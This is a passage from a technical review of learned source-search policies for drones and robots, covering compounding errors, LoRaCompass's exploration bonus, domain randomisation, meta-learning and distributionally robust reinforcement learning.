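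The type of action also matters. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when the learner chooses a continuous quantity such as a motor force, even if the physical system damps disturbances on its own. Their result covers simple, smooth policies trained only on demonstrations. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. It might affect a search policy that sets a drone's velocity, but not one that picks one of four directions or stops.

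### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the situations its own mistakes create, because the simulator carries out whatever move the policy chooses. As with DAgger, this mostly removes the classical reason for quadratic growth at the training site. He and colleagues found this kind of difference in the tag search, where a network trained only to predict good moves learned faster than one trained by policy gradient but found the tag less often.

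At a new site, the protection weakens. Unfamiliar readings lead to unfamiliar histories, and the policy hasn't been trained to recover from them. Its error rate in training no longer limits its error rate in use, which is the behaviour-cloning problem in another form. Results about how many demonstrations a learner needs don't apply here, since there are no demonstrations, but the bound u · T · ε does, because its proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. For a searcher that knew the tag's position, a wrong step would add about two moves, so u is small as long as the search can continue. However, ε, measured along the policy's own path at the new site, may become large.

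A policy may not learn to recover from its errors even if it gets new readings at every step. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked small errors in robots trained by imitation. Choosing a new action from fresh observations often stopped an error from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably. The study recommends training policies on deviations they must recover from. Song and colleagues offer some support for this. When they trained the expert with more random motor noise than the learner would face, the learner did better, and substantially better with the humanoid figure.

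LoRaCompass's reinforcement learning credits each move only with its own reward of +1 or −1, not with the rewards that follow. A detour that gathers useful readings but leads away from the tag earns −1 in training, even if it would save fifty moves later. Training therefore does little to teach the network such detours, and LoRaCompass adds exploration with a separate formula.

### A wrong move changes the next readings

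A searcher that turns the wrong way takes its next reading from the wrong place, so its errors affect the evidence it will use to correct them. This differs from identifying photographs, where someone who gets one wrong can still get the next one right. A wrong move can help the searcher, because a step away from the tag lowers the signal and the searcher can turn back with an extra reading. It does harm when the new reading supports the original mistake or adds no information.

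The walk on a line draws every error independently, so it leaves out errors that repeat in the same place. Suppose a policy on a line of 20 cells always chooses correctly in 19 of them and always turns back in the other. It is right in 95% of cells, but a searcher that starts on the far side of the bad cell from the source never reaches it. If the errors were independent and the policy were still right 95% of the time, the searcher would arrive in about 22 moves on average. On a map, a searcher can go around a bad cell, but only if something makes it move sideways. Domain shift tends to produce repeated errors because a wall that reflects the signal does so on every visit.

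He and colleagues describe the simplest trap, a loop between two neighbouring cells. The network gives the highest probability to east in the western cell and to west in the eastern cell, so a greedy searcher, which always takes the most probable move, goes back and forth between them. Its inputs barely change, because the network's visibility map records only whether the searcher has visited a cell, not how often, and the average reading in each cell settles as readings accumulate. After ten readings, an eleventh that is 10 dB away from the average shifts it by only 0.9 dB. The searcher therefore becomes less likely to leave the loop the longer it stays there.

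Loops can also involve many cells, which makes them harder to detect than a simple reversal of the last move.

A searcher that drifts away does keep getting new readings, but they become less and less informative. It might follow a street along which the signal carries well, or leave the tag's range. Out of range, p falls to about one half, so the searcher moves almost at random. A random walk needs about r² moves to get r cells from where it began, so returning from 20 cells outside the range could take about 400 moves, most of the horizon.

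Stopping too early is the most harmful error if the stop is final. Suppose the policy wrongly stops with probability 0.002 at each move. It avoids a false stop in 90% of searches that need 50 moves, but in only 67% of those that need 200. Slightly worse choices of direction can therefore make a false stop more likely, because they lengthen the search.

Requiring several stop decisions in a row protects against occasional errors. If the chance of a false stop is 10% at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of four in a row is 1 in 10,000. But a searcher standing still gets nearly the same input each time, so a policy that has misread the signal level at a new site may well make the same wrong decision four times.

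LoRaCompass ended within 100 m of the tag in 94% of searches and within 500 m in 98%, so about two-thirds of its failures ended between 100 and 500 m away. This suggests that small loops and early stops are a bigger problem for this policy than drifting far away. These near misses may also be much less serious for a rescuer, since a person 300 m away may be within earshot.

### The exploration bonus

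To prevent loops, He and colleagues add a bonus to the network's probability for each action, and the searcher takes the action with the largest sum. The bonus for action a is

g(a) = β · [(e^(αΔv) − 1) / (e^(αΔv) + 1)] · [1/√n − 1/√(n + 1)]

The weight β sets the overall strength of exploration, and He and colleagues use β = 8.

The middle factor depends on Δv, the reference signal strength measured at the tag minus the current reading. With their setting of α = 0.5, the factor is zero when the two are equal, 0.85 when the reading is 5 dB below the reference and 0.99 when it is 10 dB below. It effectively turns exploration off close to the tag, so that the network can decide whether to stop. If the reading is stronger than the reference, the factor becomes negative and favours known cells.

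The last factor rewards moving to cells with few visits. n is one more than the number of earlier visits to the cell the action leads to, so n = 1 for an unvisited cell. The square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n readings is likely to be from the true mean. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference between the two terms estimates how much one more reading would reduce the uncertainty.

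Far from the tag, where the middle factor is almost 1, the bonus takes these values:

| The move would be the searcher's | n | 1/√n − 1/√(n + 1) | Bonus with β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first visit to the cell | 1 | 0.293 | 2.34 |
| second visit | 2 | 0.130 | 1.04 |
| third visit | 3 | 0.077 | 0.62 |
| fourth visit | 4 | 0.053 | 0.42 |

Suppose the searcher in the two-cell loop has just moved from the western cell to the eastern one, where the network gives west a probability of 0.6 and north 0.2. West scores 0.6 + 1.04 = 1.64, and north, an unvisited cell, scores 0.2 + 2.34 = 2.54, so the searcher goes north and the loop never starts.

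It would go north even if the network gave west a probability of 1. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, but the bonuses for a fresh cell and a once-visited one differ by 1.30. So whenever the current reading is more than about 4 dB below the reference, the searcher enters a fresh neighbouring cell if there is one. It can't stop in that case either, because stopping counts as another visit to the current cell. Until visited cells surround the searcher, the network only determines which fresh cell it enters. After that, the bonus still breaks many loops, but a very confident network can keep a loop going if the searcher has visited every neighbouring cell at least twice.

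### How much of the robustness is learned

LoRaCompass's resistance to loops and early stops thus comes partly from a hand-written rule against revisiting a cell while a new one is available. This rule would work with any network, even a badly trained one, at any site where the signal reference is roughly right. The success rate rose with β and levelled off at about β = 8. The bonus starts to outweigh the network's output completely at β ≈ 6.1, so the policy did best at weights where the network had no effect on whether it turned back.

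The network must still contribute a good deal. A searcher that avoided its own trail but chose at random among unvisited cells would have no tendency to approach the tag. LoRaCompass's number of moves grew almost in proportion to the starting distance, which is hard to explain unless the network tends to choose moves toward the tag.

He and colleagues compared the bonus with three other ways of choosing moves from the same network:

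- Greedy selection had a low success rate because the searcher got trapped.
- Epsilon-greedy selection, which takes a random action with a small fixed probability, escaped more traps but made searches less efficient.
- Sampling, which draws each move according to the network's probabilities, had similar benefits and costs.

The bonus gave both a high success rate and high efficiency. Random moves, by contrast, break loops slowly. If a tenth of moves are drawn at random from the five actions, a searcher in the two-cell loop has a 6% chance of leaving it on each move. It therefore takes about 17 moves on average to leave, and it may re-enter the loop immediately.

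The greedy result shows that the network alone isn't robust. It also complicates the comparison between LoRaCompass and the earlier learned policy, CMIYC, which had no such bonus. He and colleagues don't report two tests that would help. Adding the bonus to CMIYC would show how much of LoRaCompass's lead comes from its maps and training, and pairing the bonus with an untrained network would show how well it works by itself.

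The bonus is also weak at new sites because it relies on an absolute signal level. If the missing person's tag transmits at 10 dB below the reference tag, the middle factor is still 0.99 in the tag's own cell, so by the formula the searcher would leave for any fresh neighbouring cell instead of stopping.

### Searches that ignore half the instructions

He et al. argue that the errors of earlier learned policies propagate through the search and cause large localisation errors. One of their experiments tests part of this idea. At each step, the searcher followed LoRaCompass with a certain probability and otherwise picked one of the five actions at random. Even when it followed the policy half the time, it succeeded in more than 90% of searches.

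The random draw sometimes matches the recommended action, so the searcher carried out about 60% of the recommendations. The other 40% of its moves were arbitrary, which would be disastrous if each wrong move made the next one much more likely to be wrong.

The walk on a line explains why it wasn't. Random moves cancel out on average, so following the policy half the time halves the average progress per move. If a policy is right on 70% of its moves and starts 20 cells away, the average search lengthens from 50 to 100 moves, well within the limit of 500. If it is right on only 55%, the average search would lengthen from 200 to 400 moves, and the success rate would fall from 96% to about 75%. The result therefore suggests that LoRaCompass is usually right on well over 55% of its moves.

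These random errors are unusually harmless, however. They don't depend on the searcher's position, so they don't bias it in any direction and can even break a loop. GPS still records where the searcher went, so each reading enters the map in the right place. An error caused by domain shift is more like the one bad cell on the line, because it recurs whenever the searcher returns to the same place. A stricter test would give the policy wrong readings that stay the same in each cell throughout the search.

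The experiment also doesn't cover false stops. Stop was one of the five random actions, so it came up by chance on 10% of moves. If each stop had ended the search, only 12% of searches would have lasted 20 moves, and a success rate above 90% would have been impossible. A stop must instead have kept the searcher in place for a step.

For LoRaCompass, isolated wrong moves mostly lengthen the search, so the claim that errors cascade is too broad. Repeated errors trap the greedy version of the same network. They may also explain CMIYC's failures at new sites, but He and colleagues don't report how many of the failed searches ended in loops, drifts or early stops.

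## Does training on many varied sites help?

A policy trained at one site never meets the readings of another, so its training doesn't discourage habits that work only there. Domain randomisation changes the simulated site from one search to the next. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, ν for the distribution they come from, and J(π; ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π under those settings. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the average

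E over ξ ~ ν of J(π; ξ)

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws settings ξ from ν and builds a site from them.
2. It places the source and the searcher at random and runs a search, keeping ξ fixed throughout.
3. The usual reinforcement-learning rule updates the network, which never receives ξ as an input.
4. The program discards the site and draws a new one.

A search simulator can vary how fast the signal fades, where the obstacles stand, the wind, the source's strength, the noise level and the sensor's lag. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Radiation Source Search*, each simulated search has a randomly drawn source strength between 100 and 1,000 counts per second at 1 m, a background between 10 and 50, and one to five obstructions. A reading of 10 counts above background could therefore come from the weakest source 3.2 m away or the strongest one 10 m away. A policy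 that estimates distance directly from the count would earn a high reward if the source strength were fixed, but with this range it would fail in many of its training searches.

The study also describes an earlier learned policy for radiation search, which trained with a single wall of varying size. It worked when the test layout matched those in training but needed retraining for new ones.

### One cautious rule, or a policy that adapts

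Suppose half of the simulated towns have a path loss exponent of 2 and half have 3.5, as in the earlier example. A policy that sees only the current reading must respond to it in the same way in both kinds of town. A reading of −110 dBm may mean the tag is 3 km away, so the policy may learn to stop only at −80 dBm. This keeps the searcher from stopping too far from the tag, but in a town with an exponent of 3.5, the searcher could cross the tag's cell several times without getting a reading that strong.

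Training on both kinds of town rewards a policy for using its first few moves to tell them apart. The policy learns to behave differently in response to different patterns of early readings, without learning the exponent as a number. It can do this only if the network has memory and the towns produce visibly different readings.

### What the theory guarantees

The main theoretical result comes from *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which models the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which is identical to the real one. Each run uses one randomly chosen environment throughout. The agent sees its own state but not which environment it is in. This has the same structure as the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, except that the designer chooses the set of environments.

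Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible policy for the average over the set. They then ask how much reward it loses in the real environment compared with a policy designed for that environment. With at most one point of reward per step and a horizon of H steps, the loss is at most of the order of

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

D is the diameter, the expected number of steps to get from any state to any other by the best route. Because the bound grows roughly with √H, the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer.

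Part of the proof is short. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every environment of the set, and therefore at most C on average. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses in the M environments then add up to at most M · C. None of them is negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most M · C.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. This policy needs memory because it explores and learns from what happens. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H. If every pair of environments also differs by at least δ in the outcome of some action, the policy can try that action, identify the environment and behave optimally from then on. The loss then grows only with powers of log H, but the bound contains a factor of 1/δ⁴, so the bound is very large when environments are hard to tell apart.

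The diameter assumption rules out mistakes the agent can't undo, such as a crash or a final decision to stop. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H even with memory.

The bound is far too loose to certify a search policy. With 10 environments, 500 moves, D = 1 and a constant factor of 1, it comes to about 2,060 points, but no policy can lose more than 500. The bound would be even looser for a real search, because the source's position is also hidden. On the tag search's grid of 1,600 cells, each possible position counts as a separate environment, so M is at least 1,600 for a single town. The theorem is more useful as an argument for memory than as a reason to trust a particular policy.

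Chen and colleagues also treat simulators with infinitely many possible settings. The main term of their bound for this case is divided by the probability that ν produces an environment close to the real one. If the range excludes everything close to the real site, this probability is zero and there is no guarantee. But widening the range weakens the guarantee. With six independent settings drawn uniformly, doubling the width of every range makes a draw close to the real site 64 times less likely.

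### How wide the variation should be

Experiments with other robots show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three widths of randomisation for a walking robot that has to match a commanded speed. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ranges. The paper attributes the increase in error from intermediate to wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

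*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) similarly found across several tasks that, near the simulator's standard settings, narrow randomisation often improved performance, while broader ranges could reduce the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the algorithm.

Too much variation can also stop a policy from learning at all. To avoid this, *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts training with little or none and widens the range of variation only after the policy reaches a certain success rate.

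How the settings are combined matters as well as how widely they vary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy to ignore things it should respond to. For example, a radio simulator that drew the fading rate and the number of buildings independently would produce towns full of tower blocks where the signal fades as it does over a field. Training on such towns would not teach a policy to use nearby buildings as a clue to how the signal behaves.

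As noted earlier, odour-search policies trained in mild wind transfer to strong wind, but those trained in strong wind don't always transfer to mild wind. This suggests that training ranges should extend further on the difficult side.

### Ranges that widen automatically

OpenAI automated the choice of range in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from settings calibrated to the real robot and tests the policy at the edges of the current ranges. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a range widens at an edge if the policy performs well there and narrows if it performs poorly. In a tag search, training might start with an exponent of 2.7 in every town. Once the policy could also find tags at 2.8, the range would grow to include 2.8.

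The method did better than manually set ranges, and its policy solved a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand. OpenAI found that the policy adapted to the physical hand through its recurrent memory, with no change to its weights. This was early evidence that enough variation in training can produce an adaptive policy.

Later methods adjust the shape of the distribution as well as its width. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one such method, DORAEMON, to a laser. DORAEMON spreads the settings as widely as it can while the policy still succeeds in more than half of its attempts. Curtis, Li and colleagues use a neural network to represent the distribution in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025). They report more robust policies than with simpler distributions in six simulated tasks and one real one. *Generalizing HVAC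 Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar network, which can represent settings that vary together, such as a building's window area and its capacity to store heat.

All of these methods choose settings by how well the policy copes with them, not by whether they occur in the real world. If the policy can't handle steep hills, automatic widening stops before reaching them, even if most missing hikers are in the hills. It can also spend a lot of training on easy conditions that never occur.

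### Ranges fitted to real data

Measurements from real sites can supply the missing information. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits the distribution to recorded data before training begins. It assumes that the settings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and chooses the values that make the recorded data most probable. For a signal survey with a tag at a known position, this means maximising

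Σᵢ log E over ξ ~ N(μ, Σ) of P(vᵢ | uᵢ, c; ξ)

where vᵢ is the reading taken in cell uᵢ and c is the tag's cell. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with enough data, μ approaches the true settings and Σ approaches zero. The proof requires that some setting of the simulator reproduces reality exactly and that the data can distinguish it from all others. They also cite experiments in which such fitted distributions transferred better than uniform ranges set by hand.

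A spread of zero means no randomisation. That is right for a robot that will work where the data was collected, but a searcher usually goes somewhere else. Fitting the method to one town would produce a precise simulator of that town and bring back the original problem. For search, the fit needs data from many towns and has to keep ξ constant within each town while letting it vary between towns.

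Two towns are too few to estimate the range of exponents from data alone. The fitted exponents for Bonn and Oulu, 1.58 and 2.65, have a mean of 2.1 and a sample standard deviation of 0.76. A range of two standard deviations around the mean would run from 0.6 to 3.6, and the lower end is physically implausible for a signal spreading across a town. Researchers would have to combine the data with physical limits on the exponent.

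### Meta-learning without a reward

Meta-learning trains a policy to improve during its first few attempts at a new site. One version, RL², gives a recurrent network the current state, its previous action and the reward for that action. The network's memory carries over between attempts at the same site, and training maximises the total reward across all of those attempts. The policy can therefore use its first search partly to learn how the site behaves. Another version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), trains starting weights that a few updates at the new site can turn into a good policy.

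Both versions need a reward at the new site, RL² as an input and MAML to compute its updates. In a real search, the usual distance-based reward isn't available. There are several ways around this, none of them free:

- The policy can use a reward it can measure, such as received power. But reflections can make this reward highest in the wrong place.
- The team can hide a second tag at a known position and practise on that. At two minutes per move, a practice search of 50 moves takes 100 minutes. This might be acceptable before a factory starts using a leak-finding robot, but not after a child has gone missing.
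- The policy can adapt from its readings alone, with the reward used only in training. For a recurrent policy, this is simply domain randomisation with memory.
- The team can use readings from the new site to correct the simulator and then retrain. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes a method that does this after a few real interactions. In a search, the source's unknown position makes the correction harder, and retraining takes time.

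Adapting from readings alone looks like the best default for emergency searches, because there may be no second attempt at the same site, and if there is one, the tag will probably be somewhere else. The noise level and the tag's power might carry over, but much of the pattern of reflections around the first tag would not.

### Odour searchers in changing wind

In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained simulated insects to find an odour source in a 12 by 10 m arena. Each search began at a random position, heading and moment in the plume's development. The simulator removed up to 70% of the odour puffs, and during most of the training the wind changed direction about every three seconds.

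Singh and colleagues measured the value of memory by comparing recurrent networks with networks that saw only the latest 2 to 12 observations. The recurrent networks generally found the source more often, with the largest advantage in changing wind. The other networks also did better in changing wind when they had a longer history. Twelve observations cover only about half a second, so even the longest history usually didn't include the last change of wind. Singh and colleagues found that the recurrent networks kept a running record of odour encounters over roughly two seconds, along with the time since the last encounter.

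The recurrent searchers also learned to follow the line of the plume instead of flying straight upwind. After the wind turns, the odour is still spread along its old path for a while, so flying upwind can lead away from it. Training only in steady wind would not teach a policy the difference, because the two directions coincide.

These results are good evidence for memory but weaker evidence about unfamiliar sites. The test with sparse odour kept 40% of the puffs, which is within the training range of 30 to 100%. In the test with a single change of wind, the wind turned by 45°, and training included turns of up to 60°. The wind speed was always 0.5 m/s. Singh and colleagues also analysed only the best five of 14 networks of each type, chosen by their success in the tests, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They did not compare these networks with a policy trained without the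 variation.

### A light-seeking drone

*Tiny Robot Learning (tinyRL) for Source Seeking on a Nano Quadcopter* (Duisterhof, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) reports real flights of a drone that weighs about 33 g and looks for a lamp in a room of roughly 5 by 5 m. The simulator varied the lamp's position and the positions and density of the obstacles. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, received four laser distances and two inputs computed from the light readings.

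In 32 flights with zero or three obstacles, the trained drone reached the lamp 94% of the time, close to its 96% in simulation. A hand-written exploration rule succeeded in 75% of comparable flights. Because that rule doesn't use the light, much of the difference may come from having a useful sensor. With seven obstacles, more than it had ever faced in simulation, the trained drone succeeded less often but still did better than the rule.

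Training varied the room's layout but not how the light fades with distance. Duisterhof and colleagues measured the lamp's brightness at different distances in the test room and built that curve into the simulator. The flights therefore show transfer to new layouts with a known signal, which is easier than finding a tag in an unsurveyed town. The researchers also added noise with twice the standard deviation they had recorded, because they expected a tilting drone to get less stable readings. This is an easy precaution when the noise in use is uncertain.

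The network had no recurrent memory, but one of its inputs compared the current brightness with a running average. When Duisterhof and colleagues used the unfiltered change in brightness instead, the success rate was only 30%, so varied training doesn't make up for an input that is mostly noise.

### More sites, or more kinds of site?

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the choice of training sites affects performance elsewhere. Their simulated robot drives to a goal while avoiding walls and obstacles, detected with a laser scanner. Four programs generate the maps: one scatters obstacles over open ground, one builds mazes, one connects passages at irregular angles, and one assembles tiles into warehouses, caverns and other layouts. The researchers trained one policy on each type of map and a fifth on all four, then tested every policy on 1,000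 maps of each type. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular passages | Tiled layouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Irregular passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiled layouts | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
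| All four types | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The simulator generated new maps every million steps while the policy trained on scattered obstacles for 100 million steps. The policy still reached the goal in only 3.3% of mazes, because it drove straight at the goal and hit the walls. Training on many sites therefore helps little if they all share a feature that the new site lacks. For radio search, ten sites with different terrain might prepare a policy better for a river valley than a hundred flat suburbs would.

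The policy trained on all four types had the same total amount of training as each specialist, so only about a quarter of its training was on each type. It still came within 0.4 percentage points of the specialist on every type of map, and slightly beat two of the specialists. Unlike in the humanoid experiment, training on varied maps reduced performance almost not at all. One possible reason is that the robot can tell what kind of map it is in because its laser scanner shows the walls, whereas a humanoid has to infer a change in friction or mass from its own movements. In this respect, a searcher with a single signal reading is more like the humanoid.

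Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about search. The robot always knows the direction and distance of its goal, so it has to find a route but not a source. The 91.5% success rate was also measured on new maps of the same types used in training. A natural next test is to train on three types and measure success on the fourth. The single-type results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on which type was left out, since the policy trained on tiled layouts had a success rate of 93.5% on irregular passages but only 58.9% in mazes.

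Jestel and colleagues also compared memory with better inputs, using policies trained on all four types. Adding a recurrent layer raised the average success rate from 90.2% to 93.5%, mostly by reducing failures in mazes. Adding directions from a conventional route planner, which needs a map, raised it to 98.9%, and memory brought no further benefit. A simple hand-written controller with the same planner reached 96.8% at 1 m/s, better than the learned policies without the planner, but the controller crashed often at higher speeds.

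On a real robot, the policy without memory drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. The recurrent policy entered it once and then found its way to the goal. This comparison used only one layout, so it illustrates the value of memory but doesn't measure it.

### Plain training against specialised methods

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether specialised methods improve on plain training in varied environments. They used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and varied settings such as mass, length and friction. They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with versions that used RL² or EPOpt, which trains on the environments where the policy does worst. The table gives average success rates in percent.

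| Method | Fixed settings | Trained and tested on the same range | Tested outside the training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with a recurrent network | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. This is true of RL² but not always of EPOpt. EPOpt with PPO did better than plain PPO in all three columns and had the best score within the training range, but EPOpt with A2C barely learned.

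RL² probably scored low because recurrent networks were hard to train with the methods and the 15,000 episodes available, so its scores don't show that adapting to a site is a bad idea. It did badly even with fixed settings, where there was nothing to adapt to, and so did PPO with an ordinary recurrent network. The tasks also showed the agent its full state, which made memory less useful than it is when the source is hidden. The last column combines policies trained on a range with policies trained at a single setting, so it doesn't measure how well varied training alone works outside the training range.

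Later work also supports plain training on varied environments, but it gives more support for using memory. Singh and colleagues, and Jestel and colleagues, both used PPO to train recurrent policies that outperformed non-recurrent ones. Jestel and colleagues used 100 million steps per run, while no run in the 2018 study could have exceeded 15 million. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a single policy trained on many varied tracks raced a real drone around tracks it had never seen, without any adaptation stage. The 2026 comparison of algorithms found no evidence that randomisation systematically favours any one algorithm, so a search team would probably gain more from improving its training sites than from changing its algorithm.

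Packer and colleagues also noticed that varied training sometimes produced a better policy for the original, fixed settings. This makes some apparent successes of randomisation hard to interpret. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balances a pendulum while its mass and other properties vary by up to 10%. A policy trained with the variation scored 643 in the varied test, and one trained without it scored 440. But the second policy had scored only 428 during training, so the variation did not appear to hurt it. The first policy may simply have learned to balance the pendulum better.

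### What varied training requires

Varying the training conditions in simulation requires adjustable settings, and the tag search's simulator has almost none because it replays recorded readings. Some variation is easy to add, such as subtracting a random constant from all readings in a search to imitate a weaker tag. But no such adjustment can make readings from a suburb resemble readings from a valley, so adding new terrain would require new surveys. Surveying twenty sites as densely as He and colleagues surveyed their five would take about 1.4 million readings.

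Varied training sites are easier to produce for gas, odour and radiation searches, because their simulators compute the signal from a formula and a program can generate as many sites as it needs. However, randomising the simulator's settings prepares a policy for unknown values of those settings, not for physics that the simulator lacks. For example, varying the number and size of the obstructions in the radiation simulator never produces a wall that lets half of the radiation through, so the policy gets no practice with one.

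Computing time is usually the smaller obstacle. The light-seeking drone needed only about 100,000 training steps. The odour searchers needed five million, and training and evaluating one network took about 16 hours on a single workstation. Jestel and colleagues trained each policy for 100 million steps, equal to 116 days of continuous driving, using up to 4,096 parallel simulations. A detailed simulation of turbulent air or radio reflections would make each step take far longer to compute, unless the team computes the signal maps in advance and reuses them.

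## What does training for the worst case achieve?

Suppose a team has two search policies and ten simulated towns. Policy A finds the tag in 95% of searches in nine towns and 20% in the tenth, while policy B finds it in 85% of searches in every town. Domain randomisation would favour A because its average is higher, at 87.5%. A rescue service that can't tell which kind of town comes next might choose B, because its worst result is 85% instead of 20%.

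Distributionally robust RL looks for policies like B. It maximizes the minimum expected return over an uncertainty set of environments, rather than the average, so the result depends heavily on which environments the set contains. Most of the theory uses sets that are easy to compute with, but these poorly match the differences between search sites.

### Planning against the least favourable environment

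A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent can see the state. Its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to plan when these probabilities are uncertain. Their robust MDP has a nominal distribution P° for each state and action, and an uncertainty set U(s, a) of distributions close to it. A policy's robust value is its expected reward when every transition follows the distribution in U(s, a) that is worst for the policy.

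Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the Bellman equation for the best robust policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. Here r is the immediate reward, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. A planner can start with Q = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a factor of γ.

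The equation works because each state and action has its own uncertainty set, a property called (s, a)-rectangularity. The planner can therefore find the worst distribution for one state and action without considering the others. This independence fails when states share an unknown. For example, if one path loss exponent applies to a whole town, the worst exponent for one cell may be harmless in the next. Giving each cell its own set makes the calculation manageable, but it adds environments in which every cell is at its worst at once.

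### How the shape of the set changes the decision

Three measures of distance are common. For a distribution P and its nominal version P°, they are:

- Total variation (TV): ½ · Σ |P − P°|
- Chi-squared (χ²) divergence: Σ (P − P°)² / P°
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ P · ln(P / P°)

The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen radius, also called the robustness budget.

Suppose a risky move pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, and a sure move pays 8. Their nominal values are 9 and 8, so an ordinary planner takes the risky move. If the probability of success falls to 0.7, the KL divergence is

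0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.154

With a KL radius of 0.154, the worst-case value of the risky move is therefore 7. The sure move is still worth 8, so it becomes the better choice. Any radius above about 0.044 has the same effect, because the worst-case probability of success is then below 0.8.

The next table compares the three distances, assuming that a state with zero reward exists. Each radius is chosen so that success can fall to 0.7.

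| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst case, risky move | Worst case, sure move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Risky |
| KL | 0.154 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Sure |
| χ² | 0.444 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Sure |
| TV | 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | Risky |

The TV set reverses the decision because it can add outcomes that the nominal environment never produces. It moves a fifth of the sure move's probability to the zero-reward state, which lowers the move's expected reward to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The KL and χ² divergences are infinite for any distribution with a new outcome, so their sets can only change the probabilities of known outcomes.

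This difference matters when the set is built from recorded data. LoRaCompass's simulator has about 43 readings per cell. If none of a cell's readings is −60 dBm, that level has probability zero in the cell's histogram. Every distribution in a KL or χ² set around the histogram then also gives it probability zero, however large the radius. The set would therefore exclude a reflection that produces −60 dBm at a new site.

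Finding the worst distribution takes little computation because the minimum reduces to a search over a single number. For KL, the worst distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by e^(−V/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. The radius determines β, which sets how strongly good outcomes lose weight. In the example, β is about 7.4, so the weight of the outcome with value 10 shrinks to 26% of its original size before rescaling. For TV, the worst distribution is the nominal one with probability moved from the best outcomes to the worst one.

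### The data needs when any state is available

The easiest setting is a simulator that can start from any state. Chen, Chi and colleagues give these sample sizes for finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, and σ is the radius.

| Problem | Total samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | S·A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²) |
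| Robust MDP, TV | S·A / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²) |
| Robust MDP, χ² | S·A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²) · (1 + max(√σ, σ) / (1 − γ)) |

No method can improve on the TV formula by more than constant and logarithmic factors over most radii. The χ² formula is equally tight for very small and very large radii, with a gap at intermediate radii.

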